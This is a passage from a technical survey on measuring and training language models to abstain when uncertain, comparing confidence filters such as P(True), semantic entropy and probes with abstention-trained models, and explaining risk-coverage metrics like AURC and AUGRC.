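The score is 0 if the model gave every token a probability of 1 and negative otherwise. When the model reasons before it answers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues average over only the tokens of the final answer.

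Multiplying the probabilities instead would penalize long answers, because each probability is below 1. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the grading method also favours short answers, this bias can make the score look better at spotting errors than it is. Averaging removes the most direct effect of length, and *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) describes a correction for any remaining trend with length.

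Mean log-probability measures how likely the model was to write an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small models often gave every token of a wrong multiple-choice answer a probability above 0.999, so a threshold could barely separate wrong answers from right ones.

P(True) comes from a second prompt, which shows the model the question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is true. If ℓT and ℓF are the log-probabilities of the replies "True" and "False", then

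s = exp(ℓT) / (exp(ℓT) + exp(ℓF))

The prompt doesn't include the correct answer, so the gap in knowledge that produced an error can also make the error look right to the model, which is typically overconfident as a result. The prompt's format may also matter. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, offered the two replies as lettered options and averaged the results over both orders, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

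Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled ten more responses per question and put two answers in the same group only if each implied the other. If group c contains a share p_c of the responses, then

H = −Σ p_c log p_c, and s = −H

When all ten responses agree, H is 0 and the answer gets the highest possible score. If six responses say Paris, three say Lyon and one says Nice, H is about 0.90. The system uses the extra responses only to compute the score and still shows the original answer.

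This score fails when a model repeats a mistake. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten responses to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. All ten responses had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions, depending on the method used to group responses.

On the same test, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared semantic entropy with probes by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5. Semantic entropy reached 0.58, and the probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

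A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes at each token. With h for the hidden state at the answer's last token, a logistic probe computes

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The developer grades a set of the model's answers and fits the weights w and the constant b to predict which are correct. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also considers probes applied to the state before the answer begins, which could save the compute used to generate answers that the system would withhold.

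Probes more complicated than logistic regression may add little. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared ordinary logistic regression with twelve alternatives on paired examples from three models and three datasets. Logistic regression matched or beat all twelve, with an AUROC of 0.952.

The main weakness of probes is that they perform poorly on unfamiliar data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple and elaborate detectors were close to random outside their training data, even when the new questions had a similar structure. A probe that is a strong baseline on one benchmark may therefore be of little use on another.

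### Ranking and calibration

A filter set to a given coverage uses only the ranking of the scores. To answer 60% of the questions, it keeps the highest-scoring 60% of answers, whether the scores run from −5 to 0 or from 0 to 1. AUROC also depends only on the ranking.

A rule such as "answer if the chance of being right is above 75%" treats the score as a probability, so it needs calibration. About three quarters of the answers with a score of 75% should be correct. A common way to calibrate P(True) is to take z = ℓT − ℓF and compute

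p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αz + β)))

where the developer fits α and β to graded answers. As long as α is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so calibration cannot improve precision at a fixed coverage.

Calibration can change coverage a great deal. Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with the filter set to answer when P(True) exceeded 65%, and then 85%. With the raw scores used as probabilities, the filter answered 71.0% of the questions on average across the two thresholds, and 35.7% of its answers were wrong. After calibration on 500 graded answers, coverage fell to 20.2% and risk to 23.0%. The AUROC was 0.779 both before and after calibration. The whole reduction in risk came from answering fewer questions, and at equal coverage the two filters would select the same answers.

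Calibration may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a test that includes many questions about obscure people and things. At a threshold of 75%, the filter scored worse than simply prompting the models to either answer or say "I abstain". When Moon calibrated on the same kind of questions as the test, the filter scored clearly better than the prompt at a threshold of 50%, but its advantage at 75% was uncertain.

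### Choosing the threshold and sharing the labels

To reach a coverage of 60%, the developer computes confidence scores for a held-out set of answers and sets the threshold at the score that 60% of them reach or exceed. This doesn't require correctness labels. *AMECxSV* (2026), a paper on recognizing speakers by voice, uses the same rule. Coverage on the test will differ slightly from the target, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points for 500 held-out questions.

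An evaluator can avoid this mismatch by keeping as many of the filter's top-scoring answers as the abstention-trained model gave. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do this, choosing at random among answers tied at the cutoff. Ties are common with semantic entropy because ten responses can form only 42 different combinations of group sizes. If half of all answers have an entropy of zero, a filter set to 30% coverage keeps a random subset of them.

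Choosing a threshold to meet a target risk, or to get the best score under some scoring rule, requires labels. Those labels must come from outside the test set, or the threshold will fit chance features of the test and the filter will look stronger than it is.

The filter should also use the labelled questions that the abstention-trained model learned from. Otherwise, the comparison measures the value of extra data along with the value of learning to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues drew on the same training sets for their probes and for abstention training, with 10,000 questions each for NQ and TriviaQA and 5,000 for PopQA. They used 80% of the available questions to fit each probe and the rest to choose how much to penalize large weights. Labels help a probe learn a better ranking, but they can only rescale a fixed score such as P(True).

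### A learned selector and reinforcement learning

Terven and colleagues tested the value of those labels directly when they compared filters with reinforcement learning on short factual questions, without retrieved documents. For a stated threshold τ, a correct answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong answer scored −τ and an abstention scored 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − τ, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above τ. They tested every method at τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85 on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of NQ without source documents.

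The simplest filter was the calibrated P(True) score. For a stronger one, the researchers graded four sampled answers to each of 2,000 training questions, 8,000 in all. They trained a selector, a version of Qwen3-14B with a small set of added weights, to predict from the question and answer alone whether the answer was correct. A control used the same 8,000 labels to fit a logistic regression on the original P(True) score. All the filters used the same answers from the untuned model and were calibrated on TriviaQA.

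The reinforcement-learning runs trained the model itself to answer or reply "IDK". The four variants differed in whether training compared responses in groups of four or eight, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold or stayed at 0.75. The researchers trained the selector and each variant three times with different random seeds. In the table, coverage and score are averages over both thresholds and all seeds, and risk is calculated from the pooled answers.

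| | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, threshold stated in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.1412 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.2786 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.0242 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
| P(True) with the selector's labels | 20.1% | 23.0% | +0.0241 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
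| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.0425 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.0120 |
| RL, groups of four, one threshold | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.0094 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −0.0381 |
| RL, groups of eight, one threshold | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.0012 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −0.0356 |
| RL, groups of eight, three thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.0091 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.0225 |
| RL, groups of eight, three thresholds, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.0267 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.0769 |
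| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and got a smaller share of them wrong. Its score was 0.0183 higher (99% interval 0.0104 to 0.0259), and it was ahead with every seed. A partial human check of the grading barely changed this result. The control gained nothing from the extra labels because, unlike the selector, it could not reorder the answers. The selector's AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True).

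At the 0.65 threshold, both filters released answers to about 40% of the questions, but risk was 23.0% with the P(True) filter and 16.2% with the selector, which is good evidence that the selector ranks answers better. Most of the selector's extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where it released about 21% of the 2,000 answers, with a risk of 11.3%, while the P(True) filter released only two.

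All four reinforcement-learning variants scored higher than the untuned model with the threshold in its prompt, but the planned comparisons between variants didn't show that any of the three training changes helped consistently. Each change raised the average score on TriviaQA, though every interval included zero and the direction of the effect varied between seeds. For example, making the penalty follow the stated threshold raised the score by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds and lowered it by 0.019 with the third.

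None of the variants matched the calibrated filter's average score on TriviaQA. This is limited evidence against reinforcement learning, because the researchers didn't plan the comparison and trained each variant on only 504 questions. The selector trained on 2,000 questions but took about 40 minutes per run, compared with two hours for the variants. The selector looks like the better choice for a developer with a similar budget, but a larger training run might change the result.

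On NQ-Open, every method scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. The selector still ranked answers better than P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. But its probabilities were too high, and only 54% of the answers it released at the 0.65 threshold were correct.

### R-Tuning's claim about filtering at test time

By contrast, Zhang, Diao and colleagues report in their work on R-Tuning that training a model to express uncertainty, then filtering by what it expresses, works better than measuring uncertainty at test time. They base this on a comparison between R-Tuning-U and its ordinarily fine-tuned control, which gave the most common of ten sampled answers and used that answer's share of the ten as its confidence score.

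They measured both systems by average precision, which is calculated by ranking answers from most to least confident and averaging the precision at each correct answer in the list. R-Tuning-U scored higher in all twelve combinations of model and test, by an average of 6.1 points.

But the ten-sample vote was a fairly weak filter. It can produce at most ten different scores, so it cannot rank one unanimous answer above another. The researchers also report average precision for the same kind of fine-tuned model when its answers are ranked by probability. This simpler method beat the vote in eight of the twelve cases. On ParaRel's trained topics, R-Tuning-U led the vote by 4.8 to 6.5 points, but led the probability ranking by only 0.4 to 1.4. Against the better filter in each case, R-Tuning-U is ahead in ten of twelve, and its average lead falls to 2.8 points. That comparison somewhat favours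 filtering, because the better filter is chosen after seeing the results.

Some of that lead probably comes from better answers, since average precision rises when a model gets more questions right, and R-Tuning-U was usually the more accurate model. In another test from the same paper, the researchers kept the answers from the ten-sample vote but ranked them by R-Tuning-U's certainty. Average precision fell in ten of twelve cases, including from 89.4 to 79.7 for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel's trained topics. R-Tuning-U may judge its own answers better than another model's, so this result isn't conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that learned uncertainty ranks answers better.

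Zhang, Wang and colleagues later compared R-Tuning with stronger filters on three newer models and three datasets. At the same coverage as R-Tuning, a semantic entropy filter on the untuned model had lower risk in all nine combinations of model and dataset, averaging 23.6% against R-Tuning's 29.0%, even though the untuned model hadn't learned from the correct answers in R-Tuning's training data. R-Tuning's advantage over the ten-sample vote therefore doesn't extend to filters in general.

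### When a simple score is enough

More elaborate confidence scores don't always work better than simpler ones. In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) tested several scores on 17 datasets with BERT-base, a small language model they trained to classify text or find answers in a passage. The baseline was maximum softmax probability, the probability the model gives to its preferred answer. The alternatives included averaging many runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, and training separate models to predict errors.

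None of the alternatives consistently and considerably beat the baseline. Most did slightly better than the baseline on data like the training data, but most did worse on deliberately difficult data. A selector that learned to predict errors from the input text nearly always did worse than the baseline.

The simple baseline is less reliable for models that generate text. A classifier assigns one probability to each possible answer, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways and splits the probability among them. In all nine of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' combinations, P(True) identified the untuned model's wrong answers better than mean log-probability did, and semantic entropy was better still. Terven and colleagues also succeeded with a text-based selector, the kind that had failed with BERT-base. One likely reason is that their selector started from a 14-billion-parameter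 model that already stored many of the facts it had to check.

The results for probes and on NQ-Open show that Varshney and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar data still applies. It makes sense to start with mean log-probability, which takes almost no extra compute, and to adopt a score that needs more compute only if it ranks held-out answers better.

### Filtering with a prompt

A developer without access to token probabilities or hidden states can still make a model more selective through the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to state its confidence along with its answer. The prompt also lists rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and gives five principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. When the model abstains, a second prompt asks for its best guess, which shows how many correct answers it withheld.

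On PopQA, they compared I-CALM with a filter that used the model's stated confidence, set to the same coverage:

| | Coverage | Risk, I-CALM | Risk, stated-confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |

Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% in how well abstentions target errors, measured as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Most of that average comes from Llama, which improved by 78%, while Gemini improved by 16% and GPT-5-mini got worse by 8%. The prompts also changed the models' answers. The published rates imply that Llama would have got about 27% of all questions right under I-CALM and 30% under the prompt for the stated-confidence filter.

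Prompts also control coverage less predictably than a threshold does. When Zong and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini answered 70.4% of the questions, GPT-5-mini 29.0% and Llama 0.2%. They did not compare I-CALM with semantic entropy or a probe, so I-CALM is a useful extra baseline for a model behind an API but not yet a substitute for the stronger filters.

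## Comparing two systems at equal coverage

To compare a confidence filter fairly with a model trained to abstain, an evaluator computes the filter's risk at every coverage level, then uses the value at the trained model's coverage.

### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

The evaluator first has the untuned model answer all N questions, grades the answers, and sorts them from the highest confidence score to the lowest. The risk at coverage k/N is the share of wrong answers among the top k. The table shows this calculation for a test of ten questions, six of which the model got right.

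| Rank (k) | Answer | Wrong answers so far | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | Wrong | 1 | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | Right | 1 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | Wrong | 2 | 70% | 28.6% |
| 8 | Right | 2 | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | Wrong | 3 | 90% | 33.3% |
| 10 | Wrong | 4 | 100% | 40.0% |

The curve can rise or fall, but it always ends at the model's error rate without a filter, which is 40% here. Between 40% and 60% coverage, risk drops because two right answers have lower scores than the first wrong one. Random scores would, on average, give a flat line at 40%.

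If the answers at ranks 3, 4 and 5 had the same score, no threshold could separate them, so the filter could run at 20% or 50% coverage but not at 30% or 40%. If the software keeps tied answers in the order it read them, the curve depends on that accidental order, so it is better to average over all possible orders. One of the three tied answers is wrong, so the expected number of errors is 1/3 at rank 3 and 2/3 at rank 4, which gives risks of 11.1% and 16.7%. A filter that breaks ties at random has the same risks on average.

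### Reading the curve at the trained model's coverage

An abstention-trained model usually has only one point on this graph, because it produces no answers to rank for the questions it declines. An example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues shows why that point should be compared with another model's at the same coverage. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a second answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), and the second has the higher total accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither measure shows which model is better at abstaining, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

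They therefore set the filter's threshold so that it answers as many questions as the abstention-trained model, and compare the two risks. For the earlier example of 1,000 questions, suppose that a filter on the untuned model gets 390 right out of 600:

| | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Untuned model with filter | 600 | 390 | 210 | 65% |
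| Abstention-trained model | 600 | 420 | 180 | 70% |

Precision rose by 20 points after training, to 70%. Filtering the untrained model's answers down to the same coverage, 600 questions, raises its precision by 15 points. That leaves 5 points, or 30 correct answers, that filtering doesn't explain. This split depends on the filter. If a weaker filter left only 360 correct answers among the 600, precision would be 60%, and 10 points would be unexplained.

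An evaluator can also use the curve to find the coverage at a fixed risk. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) defines coverage at risk as the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its risk within a limit. In the ten-question example, the coverage at 20% risk is 60%, even though the risk at 40% coverage is above 20%.

When many answers share the same confidence score, coverage at a fixed risk can be very low. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics to state its confidence in each answer. With an existing training method, nearly all its scores were round numbers such as 0.8 or 0.9, and it could answer only 0.8% of questions at 5% risk. With their own method, CARE, it could answer 42.4%, although both versions got 73.1% right when they answered everything. CARE rewards the model when its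 confidence score falls on the correct side of a threshold calculated from many answers. It also includes two rewards for using varied scores. Removing one of these reduced coverage at 5% risk to 30.2%, and removing the other instead reduced it to 20.1%.

### The area under the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes the whole curve in one number. For a test of N questions, with Rₖ for the risk among the top k answers, it is the average

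AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

In the ten-question example, it is 18.9%. Random scores would give 40% on average, so a lower value is better.

A wrong answer at rank k raises the risk at that coverage and at every larger one, so it adds (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N) / N to the area. The four errors in the example, at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10, add 11.0, 4.8, 2.1 and 1.0 percentage points. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) uses this to rewrite AURC as an error rate in which confident errors count more. In a very large test, an error with a higher confidence score than a share G of all answers has a weight of −ln(1 − G). The weights average 1 over all answers, with 0.69 in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the 99th percentile of confidence.

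AURC falls when a model's answers improve or when its confidence scores rank the same answers better. The table shows one change of each kind to the ten-question example.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.83 | 18.9% |
| Model corrects the answer at rank 7 | 70% | 0.81 | 14.1% |
| Wrong answer moves from rank 4 to rank 6 | 60% | 0.92 | 14.4% |

The two changes lower AURC by almost the same amount, so AURC alone can't distinguish them. Here, they have different effects on accuracy and AUROC. AUROC falls slightly when the model corrects an answer, because the newly correct answer still ranks below the most confident wrong one.

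### Criticisms of AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives confident errors far too much weight. As a result, it can favour a system with both lower accuracy and a worse ranking. Here is a case with two systems that each answer ten questions:

| | Ranks of wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
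|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 30.3% | 10.0% |
| System B | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 25.9% | 16.5% |

System A is more accurate and has the higher AUROC, but its most confident answer is wrong. That one error contributes 29.3 of the 30.3 points of its AURC.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal with real image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier with better accuracy and a better ranking had the worse AURC because of a few confident errors out of 446 errors in total. Many of the photographs that led to such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. A few mistakes in an answer key could distort a comparison of language models in the same way.

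They propose another measure, AUGRC, the last column of the table. It replaces risk with the hallucination rate, W / N, and averages that over every coverage. If a is the model's accuracy when it answers everything, then for a large test

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

AUGRC is half the chance that, of two randomly chosen answers, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and the wrong one has the higher confidence score. It always falls when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

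The extra weight on confident errors is sometimes appropriate. A user who wants only the three most confident answers would get no errors from system B and one from system A. But for a general comparison, especially with an imperfect answer key, AUGRC seems the safer summary.

AUGRC also combines accuracy with ranking, but its formula makes the two easier to separate. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that training a Llama model for accuracy alone lowered its AUGRC on HotpotQA from 37.8% to 28.1%. If the model's ranking was at least as good as chance both times, the formula implies that its accuracy was at most 24.3% before training and at least 25.0% after, so some of the gain must have come from better answers.

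### The distance from the ideal curve

An evaluator can also compare a curve with the ideal one, which shows the highest accuracy any filter could reach with the same answers at each coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between the two the selective classification gap. In the running example, the ideal filter gets 83.3% accuracy with 600 questions answered and the actual filter gets 65%. The gap is 18.3 points because the actual filter withheld 110 right answers and released 110 wrong ones in their place.

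Such a gap doesn't prove that the confidence score is poor. Rabanser and Papernot's upper bound on the gap allows for ranking errors and ambiguous questions, but also for a model too limited to learn the best answers, chance variation in a finite test, and practical problems such as test questions unlike the training data. If each of the 1,000 answers had exactly a 50% chance of being right, no score computed without knowing which were right could be expected to beat 50% precision, but the ideal curve would still be at 83.3%.

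The gap between the abstention-trained model's precision and the ideal depends on the model's forced-answer accuracy. If training left its answers unchanged, that accuracy is 50%, the ideal precision at 600 questions is 83.3%, and the model's 70% precision is 13.3 points below it. If the model would now get 700 of the 1,000 questions right when forced to answer them all, the ideal is 100% and the gap is 30 points.

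Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the excess AURC, which is the actual AURC minus the ideal one. Putting all six right answers first in the ten-question example would give an AURC of 11.3%, so the excess is 7.6 points. For a large test, the ideal AURC is

AURC* = (1 − a) + a ln a

Excess AURC was meant to remove the effect of accuracy and measure only the quality of the ranking, but Traub and colleagues cite later work showing that it doesn't. If a model with accuracy a assigns scores at random, its AURC is 1 − a and its excess AURC is −a ln a. That is 35 points at 50% accuracy and 9 points at 90%. The ranking is equally useless in both cases, but it looks much better for the more accurate model.

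A normalized version divides the excess by its value for random scores, so random scores always give 1 and a perfect ranking gives 0. This removes the dependence on accuracy at those two extremes, but Traub and colleagues note that it keeps AURC's other problems.

### Which figure to use, and what to do when curves cross

| What the evaluator wants to know | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Whether an abstention-trained model beats a filter | Risk at the trained model's coverage |
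| How many questions a system can answer within an error limit | Coverage at that risk |
| Which confidence score ranks the same answers better | AUROC |
| Which filtered system is better across all coverages | AURC or AUGRC, together with accuracy |

AUROC is a poor way to compare systems that give different answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares ways of rewarding a small Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA. One reward produced an AUROC of 0.94 but an accuracy of only 20%. Training for correctness alone produced an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance, and an accuracy of 63%. At 60% coverage, the first model's precision could not exceed 34% even if it ranked its answers perfectly, while the second model's would be about 63% even if its confidence scores were random. The first model might well be better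 at 10% coverage.

When curves cross in this way, neither system is better at every coverage. The curves for systems A and B also cross. B has lower risk up to 30% coverage, they are equal at 40%, and A has lower risk from 50% upwards. The evaluator should show both curves and choose between the systems at the coverage where one will be used. If only part of the range matters, Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area under each curve over that part alone. In a comparison with an abstention-trained model, crossings at other coverages don't affect the result, which applies only at the coverage compared.

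### RLSR, a method that trains on AURC

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to lower its AURC directly, so their method, RLSR, is a good test of what a lower AURC means. The model states a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. During training, RLSR pools 32 responses to each of 48 questions and ranks all 1,536 by confidence. A right answer earns the weight that AURC gives its rank, and a wrong answer loses that amount. AURC only penalizes errors, so Luo and colleagues added the reward for right answers to give the model more to learn from.

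The table compares RLSR with two other kinds of reinforcement learning. RLVR rewards only correct answers. RLCR also subtracts a calibration penalty, which is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA, and are averaged over two versions of that test.

| | AURC, stated confidence | Precision at 10% coverage | Precision at 50% coverage | AURC, self-consistency |
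|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 60% | 46.0% | 37.8% | – |
| RLVR (accuracy only) | 56% | 45.5% | 41.8% | 37% |
| RLCR (accuracy and calibration) | 51% | 53.5% | 50.4% | 42% |
| RLSR | 44% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35% |

RLSR's lead depends somewhat on how the model generates its answers. The figures above, where RLSR leads by 7 points, come from the model's most likely response. Over five runs with a little randomness, average AURC was 47.8% for RLSR and 50.9% for RLCR, a lead of 3 points.

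Luo and colleagues don't report AUROC, and they show accuracy at full coverage only as the end of each curve. There, RLSR's risk was typically about the same as the other methods' or slightly higher. Its advantage appeared as coverage fell, which suggests that its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably. They also looked at only the questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, so that differences in accuracy could not affect the result. On these questions, average confidence was higher in right answers than in wrong ones by 0.37 for RLSR, 0.06 for RLCR and 0.01 for RLVR. This also supports the idea that RLSR ranks answers better, though a model can widen the difference by spreading out its scores without changing their order.

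Rodriguez and Rohrbach later tested an adapted version of RLSR and published both accuracy and AURC. The last column of the table below is a rough substitute for AUROC. It uses the formula for the ideal curve to place each ranking on a scale from random (0%) to perfect (100%).

| HotpotQA | Accuracy | AURC | Ideal AURC | Progress from random to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 87.7% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
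| RLCR | 86.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% | 61% |
| RLSR, adapted | 86.6% | 8.6% | 0.9% | 39% |
| CARE | 87.6% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 69% |

RLVR's AURC equals its error rate, which is what random scores would give. RLSR was 1.1 points less accurate than RLVR, so its improvement in AURC came entirely from better ranking. But RLCR ranked answers better than RLSR did, whereas Luo and colleagues found the reverse. The adaptation may have weakened RLSR, so it's unclear whether RLSR or RLCR is the better method.

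Part of the gain can also come from better answers. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested the HotpotQA-trained models on other subjects, RLSR's average AURC was 37.7%, against 46.0% for RLVR, a difference of 8.3 points. RLSR was also more accurate, at 58.8% against 53.9%. RLVR's AURC again matched its error rate almost exactly. With random confidence scores, RLSR's AURC would have equaled its error rate of 41.2%, so about 4.8 points of the difference came from better answers and about 3.5 from ranking.

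Luo and colleagues also tested the models on medical exam questions, with a threshold set to reach 75% precision. On 1,273 new questions, RLSR answered 3.0% with a precision of 78.9%, while RLCR answered 1.4% and missed the target at 72.2%. That is only about 38 answers for RLSR and 18 for RLCR, and if one more of RLCR's answers had been right, its precision would have been above 75%. RLVR could not reach the target at any threshold.

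Accuracy training can still be a good basis for a filter, despite RLVR's poor results with stated confidence. The last column of Luo and colleagues' results instead uses self-consistency, the share of eight responses that agree on the answer, as the confidence score. This change lowered RLVR's AURC from 56% to 37% without retraining. RLSR had led by 12 points when both systems used stated confidence, but RLVR with self-consistency is well ahead of that version of RLSR. When Luo and colleagues retrained RLSR to use self-consistency too, it led RLVR by only 2 points. RLSR with stated confidence still has a practical advantage, because it needs one response per question instead of eight.

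## Splitting the difference into better answers and better choices

In the example of 1,000 questions, the abstention-trained model and the filter on the untuned model both answer 600. The trained model gets 420 right (70%) and the filter gets 390 (65%). Because they answer the same number of questions, the trained model's 5-point lead must come from better answers, better choices about which questions to decline, or both. Zhang, Wang and colleagues derived a formula for measuring each part.

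### The formula

The untuned model first answers all N questions. After abstention training, each of its right and wrong answers has become right, wrong or declined. A corrected answer removes an error, a spoiled answer (one that was right before) adds an error, and declining a question that the untuned model got wrong also removes one. So

wrong answers after = wrong answers before − (corrected − spoiled) − wrong answers withheld

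Declining a question that the untuned model got right leaves the number of wrong answers unchanged, but it uses up an abstention. At coverage c, the system answers cN questions and declines (1 − c)N. Dividing the equation by cN gives

risk = r₀/c − answering gain − ((1 − c)/c) × rejection precision

where

- r₀ is the untuned model's error rate when it answers everything
- answering gain is the number of corrected answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of questions answered
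- rejection precision is the share of declined questions that the untuned model would have got wrong

A filter doesn't change any answers, so its answering gain is zero. When a filter and a trained model start from the same untuned model and have the same coverage, r₀/c is the same for both and cancels out:

filter's risk − trained model's risk = answering gain + ((1 − c)/c) × difference in rejection precision

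In the running example, r₀/c is 83.3% and (1 − c)/c is 2/3. The filter withholds 290 wrong answers and 110 right ones. The table shows three ways the trained model could reach 420 right answers.

| | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Net corrections | Answering gain | Rejection precision | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the untuned model | 290 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 72.5% | 35% |
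| Trained model, better answers only | 290 | 110 | 30 | 5 points | 72.5% | 30% |
| Trained model, better choices only | 320 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 30% |
| Trained model, better answers and worse choices | 260 | 140 | 60 | 10 points | 65.0% | 30% |

If the trained model withholds as many wrong answers as the filter, its 5-point lead comes entirely from 30 net corrections. If it withholds 320 wrong answers, the lead comes entirely from better choices about which answers to withhold. In the last row, better answers add 10 points and worse choices subtract 5.

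Rejection precision affects risk much more at low coverage. A one-point change in it changes risk by 4 points when a system answers 20% of the questions, by 1 point at 50%, and by about a tenth of a point at 90%. Rejection precision also depends on how hard the questions are. A system that declines at random has an average rejection precision of r₀, so 80% is excellent for a model that gets 20% of the questions wrong but no better than declining at random for one that gets 80% wrong.

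### TruthRL against three filters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. They used questions from NQ, PopQA and TriviaQA and gave the models no retrieved documents. For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, they trained a separate version of TruthRL, with the usual reward of 0 for abstaining. They went through the training questions eight times, sampling five responses to each. The tests had 3,610 questions for NQ, 9,011 for PopQA and 11,313 for TriviaQA.

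One language model graded the responses during training and a different one graded the test, so that TruthRL could not score well by exploiting the first grader's mistakes. The researchers also dropped every test question to which any of the compared systems gave an invalid response, such as one that was in the wrong format or repeated itself endlessly. Most of these failures came from the untuned models. Counting them as wrong answers would have made training seem to improve the model's knowledge when the model had only learned to follow the format.

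The next table compares TruthRL with a filter that uses semantic entropy. The risks come from the published results. The last two columns show how many points of TruthRL's lead come from better answers and how many come from better choices, based on the formula and the published answering gains and rejection precisions.

| | Coverage | Filter's risk | TruthRL's risk | TruthRL's lead | From answers | From choices |
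|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | 50.6% | 46.3% | 40.5% | +5.8 | +6.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 19.7% | 33.2% | 29.1% | +4.2 | +5.3 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 72.7% | 22.1% | 16.2% | +5.9 | +6.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, NQ | 50.5% | 41.1% | 37.3% | +3.8 | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.1% | 28.5% | 31.5% | −3.0 | +1.2 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 78.1% | 18.8% | 15.4% | +3.3 | +3.3 | 0.0 |
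| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ | 77.5% | 40.5% | 33.6% | +6.9 | +6.6 | +0.3 |
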